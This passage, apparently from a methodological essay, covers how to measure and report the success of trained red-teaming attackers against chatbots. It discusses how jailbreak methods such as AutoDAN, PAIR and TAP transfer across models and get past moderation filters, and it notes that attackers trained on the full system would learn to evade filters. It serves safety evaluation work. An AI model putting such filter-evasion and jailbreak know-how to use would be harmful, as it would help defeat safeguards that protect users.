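If the checkpoints differ, it still makes sense to choose the one with the best score, but that score is still too high. Suppose the true rates also vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best score is then about 0.63 on average, while that checkpoint's true rate is about 0.57. The bank would report a gain of thirteen points from choosing this checkpoint, when the true gain is seven.

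The problem is worse with fewer goals. If eight checkpoints all had a true rate of 80% and a team scored each on 26 independent goals, the highest score would be about 91%. Luck could account for much of the 92% peak in Tava's Run 1. The calculation doesn't fit that run exactly, because every checkpoint faced the same goals.

A separate test set avoids this bias if it plays no part in the choice. Padmakumar and colleagues used one, so their 85% doesn't have this bias even though they chose the checkpoint on only 100 validation prompts. The bias returns if a team looks at the test results, tries another checkpoint and tests again. Using the test results to choose between judges, prompts or training settings has the same effect.

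Judges need a separate test set too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports adjusting a judge's instructions until its verdicts matched people's on 80% of a set of 15 cases. On the full set of 54, the verdicts matched on only 51.9%.

### Targets the attacker did not train on

An attacker may learn weaknesses that many models share or ones specific to the model it trained against. Padmakumar and colleagues found some evidence that attackers learn model-specific weaknesses. On the training goals, attackers trained against other models did less well against Gemma than against Qwen3-8B, but this pattern didn't appear on the unseen goals.

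Ozcam and colleagues switched the target of their attackers from a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters to one with 12 billion. The English attacks kept their high success rate, but the Turkish attacks succeeded much less often. Ozcam and colleagues suggest that the Turkish attacks were too similar to one another. This is plausible because a change in the target can defeat many similar attacks at once. However, the languages differ in other ways, and the larger model may have better safety training in Turkish.

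Other studies test saved attacks, rather than the attacker, on new targets. In *AdversaBench*, attacks developed against a model with 8 billion parameters also worked on one with 70 billion. *AutoRed* (2025) reports that attacks developed on small open models had high success rates against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. These results suggest that a collection of attacks can be reused on new targets. They are weaker evidence of an attacker's future success, because a collection can contain the best attacks from a long search, while a fixed attacker has to write new ones.

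A new version of the same product can be quite a different target. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with a set of persuasive requests, each sent once without feedback. The requests succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The Fable 5 result would have underestimated the success rate against its successor, Fable 5.1, by a factor of 18.

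The gap between the attacks changed more clearly across targets than their ranking did. Against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, a search that refined its attacks did far better than the single requests. Against Fable 5.1, the two were within a percentage point of each other. A team that tested only Fable 5 might have concluded that single requests were hardly worth trying.

### Released systems with filters and updates

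Many tests attack a model alone, while a released product may also check what users send and what the model answers. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these checks matter, using 417 harmful requests and a range of published attacks. The table gives three of the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model with weak safety training.

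| Attack | Succeeds on the model alone | Passes OpenAI's moderation filter | Passes Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 98% | 37% | 13% |
| PAIR | 94% | 18% | 9% |
| TAP | 98% | 28% | 8% |

The last two columns give the share of requests for which the filter flagged neither the attack nor the response. A refusal also passes the filter, so these shares are not quite success rates. Against Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN succeeded 17% of the time but passed OpenAI's filter 57% of the time, so most of what passed was harmless. An attack's success rate against the model and filter together can't exceed its success rate against the model alone or its pass rate, and it is at least the sum of those two rates minus 100%. For AutoDAN, that puts it between 11% and 13% on Mistral-7B with Llama Guard, and between 0% and 17% on Llama 2 7B with OpenAI's filter.

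Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested, and that earlier studies may have overestimated practical success. But a real product may not have the filter that catches a given attack. The attacks were also designed to defeat the model, not the filters. An attacker trained against the complete system would get no reward for blocked attacks and would probably learn to avoid the filter. The low success rates are therefore good evidence about how well existing attacks transfer to a filtered product, but weaker evidence about how safe that product is.

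A filter can also overlap with the judge. Ozcam and colleagues used Llama Guard as a judge in some experiments, so an attack succeeded when Llama Guard classified the responses as unsafe. A product that used the same classifier and threshold to filter responses would block the ones that counted as successes in the test, so an attacker with a high test score could have almost no success against the product.

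There is also little evidence about how an attack's success changes over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a dataset for testing attack detectors, describes how people look for new attacks as companies improve their models and then share the ones that work. Most such datasets don't record when an attack appeared, so researchers can't use them to measure how quickly its success declines.

None of these studies follows one trained attacker from a test copy to the released product. To do so, a team would save a checkpoint and run it on the same goals against the model alone, the model with its filters, and the public product after each update. People would need to read a sample of responses at every stage, because each change to the target can also change the judge's error rates. If the bank did this for a year, it would learn how much of the 40% remains in practice, and whether the attackers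 that score highest on the test copy also do best against the real chatbot.

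## Which figures to report and how to label them

After a year of such tests the bank would have dozens of figures, and most readers of its results would remember only one. If people are going to keep using the attacker, its fixed-attacker success rate is the best choice for that headline. The argument has three premises:

1. The headline figure should describe the performance that users will get.
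2. Users will run one fixed version of the attacker, normally the final checkpoint.
3. The whole-run success rate is an average over every version that wrote attacks in training, and nobody will run most of those versions again.

It follows that the whole-run rate does not describe what users will get, except by coincidence or when the attacker hardly changed during training.

The premise about averaging is true by definition. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, which cover only what happened in a test, from inferential claims, which extend to cases outside it. The bank's 25% correctly describes its 2,400 training attacks, but it is a mistake to infer from it how next month's attacks will do.

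The other two premises hold for the colleague who will run the attacker on next year's chatbot, but not for the engineer who only wants a list of attacks to patch. Even for the colleague, the fixed-attacker rate is a good guide only if the goals, judge and target in the test resemble those the colleague will use.

### Regret during a trial and after it

The same choice arises in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") without knowing how well each pays on average. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare two ways to score the learner. Let μ* be the average payoff of the best arm, I_t the arm that the learner picks in round t, and J_n the arm that it recommends after n rounds. The cumulative regret R_n and the simple regret r_n are

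$$R_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\mu^*-\mu_{I_t}\big),\qquad r_n=\mu^*-\mu_{J_n}.$$

Cumulative regret is the total loss while the learner tries out the arms. Simple regret is the loss from following its final recommendation once. If the arms were versions of an attacker and the payoffs were their success rates, low cumulative regret would mean a high whole-run rate, and low simple regret would mean a high fixed-attacker rate.

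Bubeck and colleagues also point out that if a learner recommends each arm with a probability equal to its share of the picks, the learner's expected simple regret is the expected cumulative regret divided by the number of picks. The whole-run rate therefore describes what a user would get on average by drawing a random attack from the log and running the version of the attacker that wrote it, but nobody chooses a checkpoint that way.

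Which kind of regret matters depends on whether wrong choices during the trial cause harm. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every wrong choice counts because the patients in the trial need a cure. A cosmetics company tests its creams before selling one of them, and Bubeck and colleagues call the cumulative regret of its test phase irrelevant. Training an attacker on a private copy of a chatbot is like testing creams, because a failed attack uses up a query and harms nobody. Training on a live service would be closer to the medical trial, because failures could alert the operator or disturb customers.

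The two aims can conflict. Suppose a learner keeps its expected cumulative regret below a constant times ε(n), whatever the payoffs. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, for at least one ordering of the arms,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_n]\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and D is a constant. The best achievable cumulative regret grows like ln n. Putting that into the formula gives e^(−D ln n), or n^(−D), so simple regret can fall only as a power of n. If the learner just tries every arm equally often, simple regret falls exponentially. A learner that avoids arms that look poor does well during the trial but gathers little evidence about whether it has misjudged them. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) concludes that low simple regret calls for different algorithms.

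This result applies to long trials. In shorter ones, Bubeck and colleagues found that strategies designed for low cumulative regret could also give better final recommendations. An attacker built on a language model also differs from a bandit learner, because one successful attack changes how it writes many others. The theorem therefore shows that the method that performs best in training may not produce the best final attacker, but we can't use it to predict how often this happens in red teaming.

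### Training scores in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train programs to play games or control robots have had much the same dispute. According to *Let's Play Again* (2019), their published scores may come from the learning curve or from episodes played after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) traces this to two views of the task. In the online view, learning may never end and results count throughout, so an average over the whole run makes sense. In the policy-optimization view, the purpose of training is to produce a single policy, which the evaluator tests afterwards.

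*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper on programs that learn to play Atari games, argues for reporting training scores. If people expect a program to keep improving with experience, it should perform well while it learns. A test after training doesn't show how long the learning took, and a program that played badly throughout training and then switched to playing well would still get full marks. These objections are reasonable for a program that never stops learning, but someone using a finished attacker has no reason to care how badly it did in its early rounds.

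The paper proposes reporting the average score over the last k training episodes at several points in the run. It criticizes the area under the learning curve, which amounts to a whole-run average, because a program can score well on it even if its performance collapses. On the game Centipede, one program scored well early and then lost its skill, yet it looked much better by this measure than a steadier program. Attacker B likewise looked better than attacker A, even though B's success rate fell to 10%.

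Whole-run averages are still used where they fit the purpose. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) define performance as the average return over all episodes of a run. They are concerned with systems that learn while operating in the real world, where a bad episode matters as much in the first hour as in the last.

Comparing one kind of score with the other is more misleading than using either kind throughout. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) compared two programs, CURL and DER, on 26 Atari games. CURL appeared to be better, but its published scores came from a protocol that took a maximum, while DER's came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER by CURL's protocol, its scores were far above CURL's published ones, so the difference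 in protocol had affected the scores more than the difference between the programs.

### Finds, learning speed and the cost of testing

If the product of a red-teaming run is the pool of attacks, the headline figure should be the yield, not the fixed-attacker result. The whole-run success rate is still a poor headline because it counts duplicate attacks and leaves out the budget.

Learning speed also matters. If two attackers both end at 60%, but one took 10,000 queries to get there and the other 100,000, the final rate doesn't show the difference. A team that must retrain its attacker every time the chatbot changes would much prefer the faster one. The whole-run rate reflects speed but mixes it with final strength. An attacker that fails throughout the first half of training and succeeds 60% of the time in the second has a whole-run rate of 30%, and so does one that stays at 30% throughout.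 It is clearer to save checkpoints after, say, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 queries and report the fixed-attacker rate of each.

Testing a fixed attacker takes extra queries, though usually not many. In Tava's runs, one test of one checkpoint took 208 attacks, or 0.6% of the 36,864 that each run used for training. All 28 tests in a run came to 16%. The bank's test of its final checkpoint added 200 queries to 2,400, about 8%. The objection to these extra queries is stronger when people judge every response, or when the target is an agent that needs an hour per task.

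A team that lacks the resources to run the test may use figures from the last few rounds of training, but in Tava's runs this would have given about 41% instead of about 70%.

Training scores are also an unreliable way to choose a checkpoint. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping the last policy, the one with the best training scores, and the one with the best scores in separate validation episodes. It used seven simulated control tasks, with 30 training runs for each. Using more training episodes to score a policy makes the estimate less noisy but mixes in episodes from earlier policies. Common selection practices often missed the best policy by a wide margin. The paper recommends a limited amount of separate validation, which for an attacker would mean testing every fifth or tenth checkpoint instead of all of them.

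The choice of headline then follows from what the user receives.

| What the user receives | Headline figure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| A collection of attacks | Distinct successes for a stated budget | The rule for merging near-duplicates |
| An attacker to run later | Fixed-attacker success on new goals | Fixed-attacker diversity |
| A judgement about a target | Share of goals broken within k attempts by a fixed procedure | An upper bound if no attack succeeds |
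| A method for training attackers | Fixed-attacker success after several training budgets | The result of every training run |

The whole-run success rate is worth reporting because it helps a team predict how many successes another run of the same length would produce, but it belongs in an appendix rather than among the headline figures.

### A label for every figure

Reporting seven facts with each figure would prevent most of the confusion: the attacker version or versions, the target version, the goals, the judge, the number of attempts per goal, the sampling settings and the query budget. The attacker version includes the attacker's instructions and starting memory, and the query budget includes any drafts.

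In Chouldechova and colleagues' formal account of jailbreaking, the system and judge that help construct the attacks can differ from those in the final test. If either differs, the label should name both the one used to construct the attacks and the one used in the final test.

The table fills in the label for the bank. The new details, like the bank itself, are invented.

| Figure | Result | Attacker | Target | Goals | Judge | Attempts per goal | Sampling | Queries to target |
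|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run yield | 90 distinct successes, from 600 in all | Versions 0 to 49 | Chatbot 3.1, frozen, no filter | 60 training goals | Judge model, cutoff 0.5 | 40 on average | Attacker 1.0, target 0.7 | 2,400 |
| Fixed-attacker success | 40% of attempts; 75% of goals within five attempts | Version 50 | Chatbot 3.1, frozen, no filter | 40 new goals | Judge model, cutoff 0.5 | 5 new attacks | Attacker 1.0, target 0.7 | 200 |
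| Fixed-attacker diversity | ADR 0.70 (mean distance 0.14, untrained 0.20) | Version 50, compared with version 0 | None | The same 40 new goals | None | 5 attacks by each version | Attacker 1.0 | 0 extra |

The sampling column gives temperatures. The diversity row needs no target or judge because ADR includes failed attacks. If the bank wanted the diversity of successful attacks alone, it would also have to send the untrained attacker's attacks to the chatbot and judge the responses. The embedding model and the rule for merging near-duplicates belong in notes under the table.

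A missing entry can make a published figure hard to use. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The team sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not publish how many of them were harmful. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the rate per response could be anything from 0.24% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640). The rate per response matters most to users because they receive single responses.

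### Spreading the cost of training

The query budget also makes it possible to compare a trained attacker with a search procedure, which needs no training. Let T be the number of training queries, p the fixed-attacker success rate and N the number of attacks that users later send, at one query each. The cost per success, in queries, is

$$\frac{T+N}{pN}.$$

Suppose training took 100,000 queries and the finished attacker succeeds 60% of the time. After 1,000 uses of one query each, it has produced 600 successes for 101,000 total queries, or about 168 queries per success. After 100,000 uses, the average falls to about 3.3.

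Suppose an attacker takes T queries to train and then sends N attacks of one query each, a fraction p of which succeed. If a search procedure needs s queries per success, the trained attacker uses fewer queries in total once N exceeds T/(ps − 1). With T = 100,000, p = 0.6 and s = 20, this is 100,000/11, or about 9,100 attacks. A team that expects to send 2,000 attacks would therefore use fewer queries with the search, even though the trained attacker needs far fewer queries per success after training.

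The break-even point depends heavily on p, so using the wrong kind of success rate can lead to the wrong decision. If the same attacker had a whole-run rate of 25% and someone put that into the formula, the break-even point would appear to be 25,000 uses. A team planning 15,000 uses would then reject an attacker that would have saved it money. A rate that is too high is just as harmful. If the success rate on the team's own goals is 30% instead of 60%, the true break-even point is 20,000 uses, and at 5% or below the attacker never breaks even with the search.

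Drafts also raise the break-even point. An attacker that uses ten queries for each attack it submits would need 50,000 uses to break even instead of 9,100. If the chatbot changes so much every 5,000 uses that the attacker has to retrain from scratch, the attacker never breaks even.

This calculation assumes that the successes from training are worthless. If users also want those successes, the formula should include them. With 2,000 useful successes from training, the break-even point falls from about 9,100 to about 5,500 uses. Near-copies should not count on either side of the comparison. A full comparison would also express both queries and computing time in money.

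### Training runs and goals as the units of evidence

How many training runs a team needs depends on its claim. If the team claims only that its checkpoint succeeds 40% of the time, one run is enough, and the uncertainty comes from the choice of goals and randomness in sampling. To claim that its training method produces good attackers, the team needs several runs, because each run counts as one observation, however many attacks it contains.

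Training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, can produce very different results. Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016). *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

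Many red-teaming papers are limited to three runs, which support only very wide intervals. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and records how much the average varies. With three runs, one sample in 27 consists of the lowest result three times, so the usual 95% interval stretches from the lowest result to the highest. For Tava's final checkpoints, this is 58% to 81%. But three random results all fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so this "95%" interval contains the median only 75% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow. A t-interval for the same checkpoints, which allows for the small sample but assumes a bell-shaped distribution, runs from about 41% to nearly 100%.

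A narrow interval around the average can also mislead, because it shrinks as the number of runs grows even though the runs still differ. Tanaka and Mahmood trained one algorithm 100 times to swing up a pendulum, and about 30% of the runs failed. The range of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the failures, and the standard error was far narrower. They recommend the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead. A team that will train only one attacker needs this kind of range, since it may get one of the failures. Three runs are too few for useful percentiles, so it is best to list all three results, as Tava does.

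Within one run, the interval should come from resampling whole goals. Tava treats each goal and its eight attacks as one unit, draws a new set of goals with replacement 2,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. For a comparison with the untrained attacker, each draw uses the same goals for both, so that a draw of easy goals doesn't favour either attacker.

If the 200 attacks in the bank's test were independent, the 40% success rate would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points and an interval of about 33% to 47%. But if every goal were equally hard, the attacks should have achieved about 37 of the 40 goals within five attempts each, and they achieved only 30. The goals must differ in difficulty, so five attacks on one goal provide less information about the overall success rate than five attacks on different goals.

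The usual correction, which Kaur applies to safety benchmarks, divides the number of attacks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attacks per goal and ρ is the correlation between attacks on the same goal. For the bank's 30 goals, the estimated ρ is about one third. Its 200 attacks therefore give about as much information as 86 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 30% to 50%. If enough goals were available, one attack on each of 200 goals would give a more precise average with the same number of attacks.

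Goals can be related as well. If the bank wrote ten of them from one template, it should resample the whole template family together.

### What zero successes allow

When no attack succeeds, the observed rate is zero, and so is the usual standard error. The result still gives an upper bound. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

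$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 200 failures and no successes, the bank could say with 95% confidence that this attacker's success rate is below about 1.5%. Kaur's examples are zero successes in 520 attempts, which gives a bound of 0.57%, and zero in 2,100, which gives 0.14%.

The bound applies to the earlier disagreement over Llama-2-7b-chat. If the attacks were independent, Lee and colleagues' zero successes in 10,000 imply a success rate below 0.03%, so sampling variation can't explain the difference from Hong and colleagues' figure, which is probably 0.5%.

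The bound holds only if n counts independent attempts, not copies of one attack, and it applies only to the attacker, target, goals and judge used in the test.

Kaur's paper turns this reasoning into a way of deciding which claims a clean result supports. It compares an unsafe model, which misbehaves at rate p_u, with an acceptable one, which misbehaves at a lower rate p_s. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds that the model is the unsafe one by

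$$\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

The table gives the number of prompts needed when the acceptable model misbehaves half as often as the unsafe one.

| Claim after a clean result | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the unsafe model have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| An unsafe model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
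| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a clean result on it is substantial evidence against a misbehaviour with a 1% rate. It is very weak evidence against one with a 0.1% rate, because it lowers the odds that the model has the misbehaviour by only 23%. Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can change the odds with a given budget. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that developers need other kinds of evidence for misbehaviour that rare, not larger benchmarks.

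The paper also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, and puts it at 1.4 times as strong for a 1% failure rate and 520 prompts. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results are then evidence of safety. The unsafe model should fail about five times and the acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure is fewer than expected from either. At a rate of 0.1%, a single failure is evidence against the model, and is 1.7 times as strong as a clean result.

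For attackers that adapt as they go, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attacks. A few campaigns can still give strong evidence if they break unsafe targets much more often than safe ones. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe targets and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the target is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it instead breaks 85% of acceptable targets, even five failed campaigns cut the odds by less than that. To estimate these rates, the bank would have to run its attacker on a chatbot it knows to be weak and on one it has good reason to trust. Kaur admits that the second estimate is harder because few models are known to be safe.

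Kaur audited eight existing test suites for their chance of detecting a halving of the misbehaviour rate from 1% to 0.5%. The chances ranged from 15% to 59%, with 23% for AdvBench and 19% for HarmBench. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. These percentages depend on the sizes of the suites and on rates that Kaur assumed, not on measured failures. The 59% belongs to the largest suite, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and the 15% to the smallest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, so neither figure has much bearing on resistance to attack.

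Kaur also reviewed nine public documents from AI developers, such as system cards. Only one result came with exact counts of failures and trials, and none came with the correlation needed to interpret it. The paper proposes a reporting template with 22 entries, including the unit that counts as one trial and the attack procedure's success rate on a model known to be unsafe. The template has no separate entry for the attacker's version, which results from a trained attacker would also need.
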